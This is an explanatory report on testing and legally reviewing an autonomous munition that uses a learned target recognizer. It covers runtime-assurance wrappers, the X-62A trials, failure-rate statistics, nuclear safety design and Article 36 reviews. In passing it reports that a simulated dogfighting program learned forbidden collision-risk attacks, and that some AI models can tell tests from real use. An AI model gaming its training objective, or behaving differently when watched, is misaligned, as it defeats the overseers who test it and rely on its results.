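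Run-time limits contain failures rather than find them. The guidebook describes "runtime assurance" as a deterministic wrapper around the autonomous software. A simple, predictable program monitors the complicated one and steers the system to a safe condition if it crosses a limit. This works even if nobody knows why the software went wrong, so the wrapper can catch failures that nobody predicted. Testers can also take more risks, since they can let the software misbehave without losing the aircraft.

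This nearly solves the whole problem for some systems, but someone has to define the limit. The guidebook calls it a significant challenge to characterize a safety boundary in many dimensions and check it in real time. A wrapper can easily keep a ground vehicle under 20 kilometers an hour, but to stop a munition from attacking civilian vehicles, it would need its own learned recognizer to identify them. The wrapper must also be verified, and it must not depend on the information that has gone wrong. This rules out another check of the munition's estimated position but allows the timer that the engineers proposed.

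### The X-62A

The best-known American trial of learned software flying a fast aircraft combined most of these methods. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, used the X-62A to find out whether programs that had learned dogfighting by reinforcement learning could fly a real jet safely. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers rebuilt so that its computers could make it handle like other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School flies it at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

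DARPA had reason to worry. In August 2020 it had held a simulated contest in which the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nothing. The program relied heavily on close, head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. Nobody dies in a simulated collision, so a program that had learned to win there might take risks that no pilot would. In this report's terms, the prediction that the X-62A would behave this way was grade 2, because people had seen the behavior in a simulator but not in that aircraft.

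The team used several layers of protection. Engineers required the programs to obey flight-safety and training rules. Pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disable the software with a switch. The team also increased the danger gradually. The learned programs first flew the jet in December 2022, but none flew against a crewed F-16 until September 2023. Those engagements began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

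DARPA reported in April 2024 that the pilots did not need the switch during the dogfights, but it did not disclose who won. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight.

The X-62A trials are good evidence that a careful team can put learned software in a fast jet without an accident. They are weaker evidence about any one version of the software, because we can learn little from the first 12 flights about a program that the team rewrote after the twelfth. The X-62A also fired no live weapons, so the trials did not test whether the software would pick the right target. The most important safeguard does not carry over to the munition, which has no cockpit. Its nearest equivalent to the pilot's switch is the operator's abort command, which never arrives in the analyst's scenario.

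### How a prediction gets into a test plan, or doesn't

Under the Department of Defense instruction on operational testing, the program manager sets up a test team at the start of the program. The team carries out a "mission-based risk assessment" to identify the functions a mission depends on and how an enemy could disrupt them. A separate assessment estimates how much independent testing the program needs. Both assessments shape the test strategy, and the test plans follow from it.

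That gives the analyst a practical reason to reword her memo. The developer can answer a software complaint, such as "The boundary check relies on an estimate that may be wrong," with a code review. If she instead writes "An enemy with a jammer and twenty plywood tanks can send this munition into a village," she is describing a threat to the mission, which the risk assessment is meant to cover.

The hazard log also helps, but less than one might expect. To protect people on the range, the program manager must give the operational testers the relevant safety documents, including any formal acceptance of risk, before any test that could endanger people or the environment. The testers must also assess hardware and software hazards when they analyze their results. Neither rule requires them to fly a trial for each hazard in the log.

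DOT&E could be the analyst's strongest ally. If the munition is on its oversight list, no operational test can start until DOT&E approves the plan, and a reviewer who knows about the prediction can reject a plan that ignores it. The list includes all major programs and any others that DOT&E adds, for example because of congressional interest. Five hundred small munitions might not qualify, in which case the service's own test agency would decide.

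A prediction can also be left out of a test plan openly. Every plan must state its limitations and how they are likely to affect the evaluation. For example, a range may be unable to jam at full power because airliners and phone networks use nearby frequencies, so the plan lists "no jamming during decoy trials" as a limitation. The test then goes ahead without combining jamming and decoys, the one combination the analyst cares about.

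The plan is deliberately hard to change once testing has begun. The test lead must consult the agency's commander about any deviation, and for programs on the list, DOT&E must also agree. This stops a program from quietly dropping the trials it expects to fail, but it also slows down a tester who sees something odd and wants to investigate it the next day. If nobody from DOT&E can be reached in time, she may go ahead with a changed event as long as she tells them soon afterward.

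The reporting requirements also favor failures that testers have observed. A test report must give the test conditions, how the testers collected the data, the data themselves, simulation results, limitations, an evaluation and recommendations. A failure that nobody has produced has no data, so it can appear only as a limitation or as an area for further investigation. Simulation could supply the missing data, but its results count toward an operational evaluation only if the test agency has formally accredited the simulation for that use or DOT&E waives the requirement. Accrediting a simulation for an unseen failure is difficult because there is no real case to compare it with. Testers can at least check parts of the simulation by comparing simulated drift with real drift and simulated responses to decoys with real ones.

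There is a good argument for this preference. A major program cannot go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has reported on the initial operational test to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A report with that much influence over a contract should rest on evidence the manufacturer can't dismiss as speculation. But the preference can mislead readers who don't look at the limitations, because a report that never mentions out-of-area strikes looks the same whether the testers tried hard to cause one or never tried.

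### Who is left to run the tests

All this takes people, and the Pentagon's central test office, DOT&E, has fewer than it did. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate work that was redundant or not required by statute, and to lay off civilian staff. The order left it with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff of 94. Hegseth argued that the redundant work was slowing the fielding of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

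A second memo, in November 2025, went further. According to GAO, Hegseth directed the Department to reduce test oversight, streamline testing requirements, and modernize test infrastructure so that urgently needed weapons would reach troops sooner.

The complaint about slowness is fair. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from ten years for a similar group in 2019. But GAO believes that the problems found in testing usually come from unrealistic plans rather than from testing itself. Programs often cite these problems as the reason they are late. If GAO is right, less testing would leave many of the faults for troops to discover.

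GAO recommends testing earlier. Its December 2025 review compared the Department's policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers from the start, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of the product, and asking users for feedback throughout. The policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely left these practices out. GAO made 13 recommendations. The Department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The review was mainly about speed, and GAO finished its draft months before the November memo, so it did not assess whether that memo would help. But early testing would also suit predicted failures, because adding a timer to the munition costs much less during design than after the factory has built 500.

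A second audit looked at AI in particular. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examined how the Department applies its "Responsible AI" guidelines, six principles from a 2021 memo that include testing and real-time monitoring. The Department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, some of which involved automatic target recognition. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gave the results:

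| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the Responsible AI principles | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

Project teams ought to find risks, so the first row is not bad news in itself. It would be more worrying if the other four teams had not looked. The second row is harder to excuse, because testers usually test against requirements, and a principle that never becomes a requirement may never be tested. However, ten projects are too few to represent all 378. Some were at an early stage, most had taken at least first steps toward the principles, and the principles are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo was not a department instruction.

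The staff who could help are also scarce. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. GAO recommended that the Department address the shortage and settle responsibilities in the forum where officials discuss Responsible AI problems. The Department agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22.

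Hegseth had given his reasons in a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That could be true of the military's AI as a whole, since an office assistant that misfiles a memo does little harm and a slow rollout has real drawbacks. It is much less obviously true of a munition that may cross its boundary, where the question is whether a few weeks of test flights are worth the delay.

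### A test plan for the munition

The testers decide to begin with the cheapest trials and to use each stage to choose the conditions for the next.

| Stage | What the testers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizer alone | Show it video of decoys, including types the developers never saw | How often it returns to a decoy, and so how long a search lasts |
| Simulation | Fly 100,000 virtual missions with different decoys, winds, link-loss times and vehicle positions | Which conditions produce out-of-area selections |
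| Bench | Feed the real flight computer false positions, from 10 to 100 meters off | Whether the boundary check misses the error, as the analyst expects |
| Instrumented flights | Fly with inert warheads, a jammed link, decoys inside the area and vehicles outside it | How fast the error really grows, and what the munition selects |
| Operational test | Have an ordinary unit launch against an opposing team that has watched earlier flights | Whether the failure appears when an enemy is trying to cause it |

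Each flight needs to last long enough for the predicted failure to appear. If the position error does grow by ten meters a minute, it will take five minutes to use up the 50-meter margin. A trial that ended three minutes after the link was jammed would therefore succeed whether or not the prediction was right. The testers set a minimum of ten minutes.

The testers also have to decide when to use the four-minute timer. If it is running, no trial will reach the fifth minute, and the failure will stay hidden even if the analyst is right. So they fly the first trials with the timer off, to find out whether the failure exists, and the later ones with it on, to find out whether the timer prevents it. The timer keeps the error within 50 meters only if the error grows by less than 12.5 meters a minute, which is not far above the assumed rate of ten. Measuring the actual rate under real jamming may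 be the most useful thing the flights do.

Flying a munition with a safeguard switched off will alarm the range safety officer. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) has argued that the Pentagon's test safety policies should account for the different risk to human life when a system is uncrewed. That is reasonable here if the warhead is inert, the range is empty for several kilometers around, and the safety officer can bring the munition down over a separate radio channel that the testers leave unjammed.

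The testers put recorders on the munition to log its estimated position and use an independent tracker to log its actual position. This lets them learn from flights in which nothing visibly goes wrong. Suppose that after eight minutes the munition's estimate is off by 80 meters, but it attacks nothing because no vehicle is close enough. If the testers counted only strikes, they would record that flight as a success. The logs show that the munition failed to detect its own navigation error, which is most of what the analyst predicted.

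Before the first flight, the testers also write down what each result will mean, so that nobody can reinterpret an unwelcome result afterward. If the munition selects a vehicle beyond the margin, the prediction moves from grade 1 to grade 3 and the design goes back to the engineers. If the error grows faster than 12.5 meters a minute, the engineers must shorten the timer or the planners must widen the margin. If the bench trials show that the munition detects its own error and aborts, the failure does not follow the causal path the analyst predicted, and the program manager can record that in the log.

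A test with no failures is the result testers hope for, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The budget allows 40 flights under jamming and among decoys. The analyst guessed that the munition would stray out of bounds once in 500 flights, so it may well stay within bounds on all 40 even if that guess is right.

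## How many failure-free trials are enough

If the munition does stray once in 500 flights under jamming and among decoys, the chance that all 40 test flights stay in bounds is 0.998⁴⁰, or about 92 percent. Testers can still calculate which higher failure rates a clean result would make implausible.

### The limit that a clean run supports

Call the chance of failure on any one flight p. The chance that a flight goes well is 1 − p. If the flights do not affect one another, the chance that n flights all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. By convention, statisticians draw the line where that luck has a 5 percent chance, so they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

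p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the probability of failure is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,497 | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| 2,995 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
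| About 3 million | 1 in a million |

The testers would need 1,497 failure-free flights to bring the limit down to the analyst's guess of one in 500, but the service is buying only 500 munitions.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. It is easy to misread this as a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below the limit, which nobody can calculate without some prior view of how good the weapon is.

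The limit also depends on the confidence level. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study of self-driving cars, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 60 flights without a failure support a limit of 1.1 percent, compared with 4.9 percent at 95 percent confidence. Because the Pentagon's directive doesn't specify a confidence level, two programs with identical test results could report very different limits.

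### What a specific prediction saves

Suppose the program manager pays for enough extra flights to bring the total with the timer switched off to 60. The testers could use them as general flights, with the mix of weather, terrain and enemy action they expect in service. If none of the 60 failed, the upper limit on the overall failure rate would be 4.9 percent. But if jamming and decoys occur together on only one sortie in 50, there is a 30 percent chance that none of the 60 flights would include both.

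The testers could instead fly all 60 sorties under jamming and among decoys. If none failed, the results would support an upper limit of 4.9 percent on the failure rate in those conditions. Only one sortie in 50 meets them, so the limit on this failure across all sorties would be 4.9 percent divided by 50, or about 0.1 percent. Supporting the same limit with general flights would take about 3,000 of them. Testing in the conditions the analyst's memo identified therefore makes each flight about 50 times as informative about the failure she fears.

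A more detailed prediction lowers the limit further. Suppose the analyst adds that the failure also requires a vehicle within 100 meters of the boundary, which happens on one in five of the jammed sorties. The testers can put a vehicle there on every flight, and the limit falls to 0.02 percent. Researchers who test self-driving cars use a related technique, importance sampling, to encounter rare and dangerous scenarios more often, according to the survey of earlier work in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026).

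The drawback is that the evidence covers fewer conditions. Sixty flights among decoys provide little evidence about performance in fog, and if the munition strays when jamming coincides with heavy rain, the testers may miss that failure. It would be sensible to keep some general flights to look for failures that nobody has predicted.

The 0.1 percent limit also depends on how often the trigger occurs. When the program rated this hazard, it considered that one flight in ten might meet the trigger conditions. At that frequency, the same 60 flights support a limit of only 0.5 percent. Both limits assume that the flights are independent, the software stays the same, and the munition behaves in tests as it would in combat (some general-purpose AI models can distinguish tests from real use).

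### Where testing runs out

Software engineers ran into the limits of this method long before anyone tried to test a learned target recognizer. Designers of life-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, often aimed for a failure probability as low as one in a billion per mission. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that if a system met this target on ten-hour missions, testers running one copy continuously would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

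Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether the trend in a program's improvement as programmers remove bugs could replace the long wait. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

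Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, and do so independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that testing cannot establish independence for very reliable software, because joint failures could be common enough to make the system too unreliable and still too rare to appear in a century of trials.

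Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. An observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. In general, after a failure-free period t₀, the chance of a further failure-free period t is t₀/(t₀ + t). If we count in flights, 60 without failure give a chance of 60/560, or about 11 percent, of 500 more without failure in the same conditions.

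Their paper also explains why software is harder to vouch for than a bridge. An engineer can overload a bridge and infer that it will hold under normal traffic. That inference doesn't work for software, which often fails on a peculiar combination of inputs and not under an identifiable stress. The munition has both kinds of part. If its position error grows by 8 to 11 meters a minute on all 60 flights, a rate of 30 would be surprising, so the measurements are more informative than a count of passes. But its recognizer may still accept a decoy after correctly rejecting 59.

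The driving study applied the formula above to the American traffic death rate, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough before people started using them.

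Ten years later, Waymo has nearly covered the shorter distance. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Based on its figures, that is about three such crashes instead of 58. This is strong evidence, but Waymo gathered it by carrying paying passengers. The company calls the data "retrospective validation" and says it uses a safety case to judge whether its software is ready. A military service with 500 single-use munitions could not build a comparable record even by firing all of them.

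The munition is not expected to be as safe as an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because designers must weigh the system's own faults against the danger from the enemy. Their later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), rejects the common reading that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the evidence available. They noted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, though the results then depend on whether the simulator and the program that judges them are correct. If the munition stayed in bounds on all 100,000 virtual missions in the test plan, the upper bound on the simulated munition's probability of leaving bounds would be 0.003 percent per mission, but this bound would not apply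 to the real munition.

### Counting what engineers already know

Judging a weapon only by its trial results ignores everything its designers did to make it safe. Bayesian methods can take that work into account, but a full calculation needs the assessor's degree of belief in every possible failure rate, and few people could honestly supply it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a reply to the RAND study, describes a method that needs much less. The assessor might state only that they are 80% confident the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many complete sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever is least favorable to the safety claim.

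Suppose the munition's engineers can justify an 80 percent prior probability that its failure rate under jamming and among decoys is at most one in 1,000, and they want to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. In the least favorable case, there is an 80 percent chance that the rate is exactly one in 1,000 and a 20 percent chance that it is just above 1 percent. Sixty failure-free flights would then raise their confidence that the rate is below 1 percent from 80 to 87 percent, and 173 would raise it to 95 percent. Without the prior belief, the standard formula requires 299 failure-free flights to support a 1 percent limit with 95 percent confidence.

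The saving is modest, and it disappears for stricter claims. If the engineers want more than 80 percent confidence in the one-in-1,000 figure itself, no number of clean flights will provide it under these assumptions, because the remaining 20 percent of the probability could sit just above one in 1,000, where a clean run is almost equally likely. The original 80 percent also needs supporting evidence, such as design analysis or a long record with a similar weapon. It is hard to see what would justify it for a new recognizer facing new decoys.

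Even so, one of the paper's authors defended simple calculations of this kind in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a safety engineers' mailing list. He agreed that the assumption that nothing changes is normally wrong, but argued that checking a claim under the best possible conditions shows how overoptimistic it is. If a program cannot support its claimed figure even under that assumption, it cannot support the figure in a war, where conditions do change.

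The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad extends the method to classifiers, including those that act as safety monitors in self-driving cars. Such a monitor can intervene when it should not or fail to intervene when it should. Salako and Muhammad found that if the log records failures but not their kind, the analysis can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. The munition's log should therefore distinguish flights on which the munition wrongly selected a truck from those on which it wrongly ignored a tank.

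They also point out that when a monitor makes a car brake and nothing happens, nobody can see whether the braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. The timer creates the same problem. If it ends an attack after four minutes, the testers must infer from the logs what the munition would have done in the fifth, which is another reason to fly the 60 flights with the timer off.

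### What breaks the arithmetic

Software updates are the most routine problem. If the engineers retrain the recognizer after the fortieth flight, a strict count restarts at zero, and the remaining 20 flights support a limit of 13.9 percent. The X-62A team is an extreme case because it kept rewriting its software between flights. One clean flight supports a limit of 95 percent, so it provides almost no information about the failure rate.

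Software changes meant as improvements usually are, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no upper bound on the harm a bad fix can do. Salako and Muhammad cite recent methods for using evidence gathered before a change to assess the software after it, at least one of which assumes that the change was an improvement. That assumption may be defensible for a corrected line of code, but it is much harder to defend for a retrained recognizer, since retraining can alter its response to images unrelated to the fault the engineers wanted to fix.

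The enemy may also adapt. The one-in-50 figure describes how often the enemy has chosen to use jamming and decoys together. If enemy commanders learn that the combination sends munitions astray, they may use it on every sortie, and the overall limit would rise from 0.1 percent back to 4.9 percent even though the munition hasn't changed. A test report should therefore give the limit under the feared conditions as well as the overall limit, because a commander facing jammers and decoys needs the limit for those conditions.

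Failures can also come in clusters, both in tests and in combat. Suppose the testers fly the 60 sorties in six batches of ten, keeping the wind, decoys and stretch of ground the same within each batch. If every flight in a batch is bound to turn out the same way, they have in effect run only six trials, and the limit is 39 percent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) deal with less extreme cases by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous test failed. A simpler remedy is to vary the conditions between flights, which the testers should do anyway.

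In combat, all 500 munitions carry the same recognizer, so a scene that causes one to fail may cause every other munition nearby to fail. A failure rate of 0.1 percent means an average of half a failure across the lot. That average could come from an occasional stray munition, or from a 1 in 100 chance that a salvo of 50 will hit the same village. The failure-rate limit is the same in both cases, but most people would think the second weapon worse.

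### How nuclear weapon designers reach one in a million

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a safety requirement that testing cannot meet. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy matters, set numerical limits on accidental detonation, and they have changed little since. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, gives the current wording:

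| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| An accident, such as a crash or fire, before it receives its enabling signals | 1 in a million per accident |
| The weapon's high explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in a million |

By the zero-failure formula, about three million weapons would have to go through accidents without a nuclear detonation to demonstrate the second limit. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, counts 32 American accidents that burned or detonated a weapon's high explosive or spread radioactive contamination. None produced even a partial nuclear detonation. If we treat these accidents as identical trials, which they were not, they support a limit of 8.9 percent.

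One of the accidents shows that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs. Weaver (2014) reports in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that one bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of them. A single low-voltage switch prevented the detonation. Some safety devices of the period armed a bomb when they sensed the conditions of a drop, and a bomb falling from a broken aircraft experiences much the same conditions as one released deliberately.

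Later in the decade, engineers at Sandia Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, began exposing components to fire and other abuse. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and impacts forced switches closed. Since they could not predict every accident, the engineers set out to design weapons that would be safe without such predictions. Their approach combines four principles:

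- Isolation: a barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts that can cause a detonation.
- Incompatibility: a switch in the barrier, called a strong link, opens only for a complex pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. A person has to enter the pattern that shows human intent, because the weapon does not store it. A wrong pattern locks the switch.
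- Inoperability: the weapon cannot detonate without a part called a weak link, which is built to fail before the barrier does.
- Independence: several safety subsystems protect the weapon, and a flaw in one should not disable the others.

In a fuel fire, for example, the weak link melts while the barrier is still intact. By the time the barrier fails, no stray current can detonate the weapon. The engineers need to know the weak link's melting point, but not how the fire started.

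Using independent subsystems greatly reduces the number of trials needed. If each of two subsystems fails once in 1,000 accidents, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in one accident in a million. With three such subsystems, all will fail in one in a billion. Proving two subsystems by trials alone would take about 6,000 trials instead of three million. Donnell says it is "impossible to test-in safety". In practice, engineers rely heavily on physical properties such as melting points, and use tests mainly to check their models and manufacturing.

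This argument relies on the weapon's design, and its weakest step is multiplying the subsystems' failure probabilities. Weaver cautions that this is valid only if the subsystems fail independently, which is harder to achieve in more complex weapons. Adoption was also slow, because military officers worried that any extra safety device might turn the weapon into a dud when they needed it, and because retrofits were expensive. In 1990, more than 20 years after the engineers proposed the approach, only about half of the stockpile used it.

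### What carries over to the munition

The nuclear limits for accidents apply only until the weapon receives its enabling signals. An equivalent limit for the munition would cap the chance that it arms itself in a truck or explodes in a warehouse fire, and the service could use much of the nuclear method to meet it. The failure the analyst predicted happens later, after an operator has deliberately armed and launched the munition.

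From then on, the munition depends on its recognizer, and the nuclear principles fit recognition badly. Designers can choose a pulse pattern unlike anything a crash would produce, but they have no control over what a tank looks like. Farm machinery may happen to resemble a tank, and the enemy builds decoys to look like one. Like the old drop sensors, the recognizer uses a feature of its surroundings as permission to fire.

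No law of physics makes a recognizer stop working before it starts making mistakes, and it may label an unfamiliar object with high confidence. Engineers can add a second recognizer as a check, but it is doubtful that the two would fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explained that separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. A half-hidden truck that is hard for one recognizer to identify will probably be hard for another trained on similar pictures. A radar and a camera would share fewer weaknesses, although a good decoy can fool both.

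The munition's purpose is also an obstacle. A nuclear weapon may spend decades in storage, so its designers can make it inert by default and require a very unusual signal to arm it. But a munition that became inert whenever its surroundings looked odd would be useless on most battlefields.

The timer, however, could work much like a weak link. Suppose it is a simple circuit that permanently cuts power to the warhead's fuze four minutes after the munition loses its link. Engineers can test such a circuit cheaply on a bench. Ten timers could complete 2,995 four-minute runs in about 20 hours. If every run succeeded, the upper limit on the timer's failure rate would be 0.1 percent.

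The failure the analyst predicted would then require the munition to stray and the timer to fail on the same flight. If the two are independent, the combined limit under jamming and among decoys is roughly 4.9 percent of 0.1 percent, or one in 20,000, regardless of how often the enemy creates those conditions. The engineers would have to look for shared causes, such as a cold battery that disturbs both the navigation unit and the timer. They would still need measurements of position error from the flights, because even a timer that never fails cannot help if the error grows too fast.

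If all 60 flights stay in bounds and the timer passes every run, the analyst's prediction remains at grade 1, but the program can now estimate how common the failure could be. The program manager adds the results to the file for the service's lawyers.

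## What legal weapons reviews must foresee

Suppose the munition's flights and the timer's bench runs all succeeded. The service's lawyers now have the results, the hazard log and the analyst's memo, and must decide whether the law allows the service to use the munition, and with what restrictions. The international rule behind such reviews dates from 1977 and does not mention malfunctions, so the lawyers have to work out how much weight to give a predicted malfunction.

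### Article 36

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, added to the Geneva Conventions' protection of civilians in wars between states. Its Article 36 requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, India, Israel and Turkey have not.

Some lawyers think states outside the Protocol must review their weapons anyway. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) presents Article 36 as a written form of an older duty to carry out treaties in good faith, and so "not new law". For example, a state that has promised not to use poison can hardly keep that promise without checking its shells for poison. The United States reviews its weapons but describes this as a matter of policy.

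*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the standard advice on how to carry out a review. It explains that the duty to review starts when a state first studies a weapon and continues through development and purchase. The duty also covers weapons bought off the shelf, old weapons that the state is acquiring for the first time, and modified weapons, if the change alters the weapon's function or comes after an earlier review. A state may also have to review weapons it already owns again after joining a new treaty. The lawyers could therefore have considered the analyst's prediction while the munition was still being designed.

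A reviewer starts by asking whether a treaty or customary law bans this kind of weapon outright, as it does poison and blinding lasers. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such. The reviewer then applies general rules, which forbid three kinds of weapon:

- weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can aim them at a specific military target or limit their effects as the law requires
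- weapons that cause combatants superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering
- weapons that may be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment

If no rule covers the weapon, the reviewer considers "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", a fallback known as the Martens clause.

The munition carries an ordinary warhead, so it raises no new issue about suffering or the environment. The lawyers need to concentrate on whether it is indiscriminate.

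Lawand and colleagues cite a customary environmental rule that would help the analyst. Under it, a lack of scientific certainty about environmental effects does not excuse a military from taking feasible precautions. A prediction of damage to a river could therefore oblige a commander to act even if it were backed only by argument. The rule has no obvious counterpart for predictions that a recognizer might mistake a truck for a tank.

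### American reviews

The United States has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol, and it reviewed some weapons long before that. During the First World War, the Army's top lawyer judged new armor-piercing ammunition lawful, but pilots hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured.

Several directives govern the reviews. Directive 5000.01, on buying weapons, requires an authorized lawyer to examine each planned acquisition. Directive 2311.01 sets up the wider program for complying with the law of war. Its 2020 text is still current, according to *DoW Issuances*, the list of directives kept by the U.S. Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense). The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* sets out the questions reviewers should ask.

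The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) explained its weapons review system in its answers to a questionnaire from a Swedish research institute. Under the manual, reviewers ask three questions: whether troops would use the weapon in a way "calculated to cause superfluous injury", whether it is indiscriminate by nature, and whether the law specifically bans its class. If the weapon passes, the reviewer looks for legal restrictions on how troops may use that type. None of the three questions covers the environment, and Lawand and colleagues note that the United States appears to have persistently objected to part of the customary rule on environmental protection.

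The Department had no single review body, and its policy generally did not specify what information a reviewer must consider. Each service set its own requirements:

| Service | What the lawyers received, as of 2017 |
|---|---|
| Army | A general description, the mission and the desired effects on the target; tests and laboratory studies were acceptable |
| Navy | A full description, the detailed plan for using the weapon, its accuracy compared with similar weapons already reviewed, its effects on people and objects, and any test data |
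| Air Force | On request, a general description, the intended use and the "reasonably anticipated effects", including tests, computer models and other technical analysis |

The Army's 1979 regulation, which it replaced in 2019, asked for the effects that the developer wanted. A predicted failure is an unwanted effect, so a developer could have supplied everything on the list without mentioning it, unless the lawyers asked for more. The Air Force's wording is better for the analyst because it covers reasonably anticipated effects. An out-of-area strike that appeared in simulations would be such an effect, and the program would have to report it even if no real munition had ever strayed.

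American reviewers give an opinion on whether acquiring a weapon is lawful, but they generally cannot attach conditions on their own authority. They can advise on training, doctrine or rules of engagement, but somebody else has to issue the training requirements, doctrine or rules. Lawand and colleagues, by contrast, recommend that the reviewing authority attach conditions when a weapon would be hard to use lawfully in some settings, such as near concentrations of civilians.

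### Expected use, misuse and malfunction

The evidence a reviewer needs depends on which uses of the weapon the review must cover. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Lawand and colleagues quote, limits the review to a weapon's "normal or expected use". A state does not have to "foresee or analyse all possible misuses", because people can misuse almost any weapon. For example, an accurate rifle is not unlawful just because a soldier can aim it at a child.

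The failure the analyst predicts belongs in the review because it would happen during expected use and in expected conditions, so a program would be wrong to treat it as just one more thing that could conceivably go wrong. In the analyst's scenario, the operator does not misuse the weapon. She draws a sensible area, names a lawful class of target and launches. Jamming and decoys are not misuse either, since a competent enemy would be expected to try them. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists spoofing and deception among the reasons why these weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

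It is harder to say how much weight a legal review should give a predicted failure. Bombs fail to explode, missiles lose their targets, and nobody thinks that one malfunction makes a weapon unlawful. The 1987 commentary's example of a weapon unlawful in itself is so imprecise that it would "inevitably" cause indiscriminate damage. A munition that strays once in 500 flights would not meet that description.

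Malfunctions still matter in a legal review, because Lawand and colleagues tell reviewers to obtain a weapon's failure rates, along with data on the accuracy of its targeting mechanism, the area it covers, and whether users can confine its foreseeable effects to the target or control them in time and space. But they do not give a failure rate that would make a weapon unlawful.

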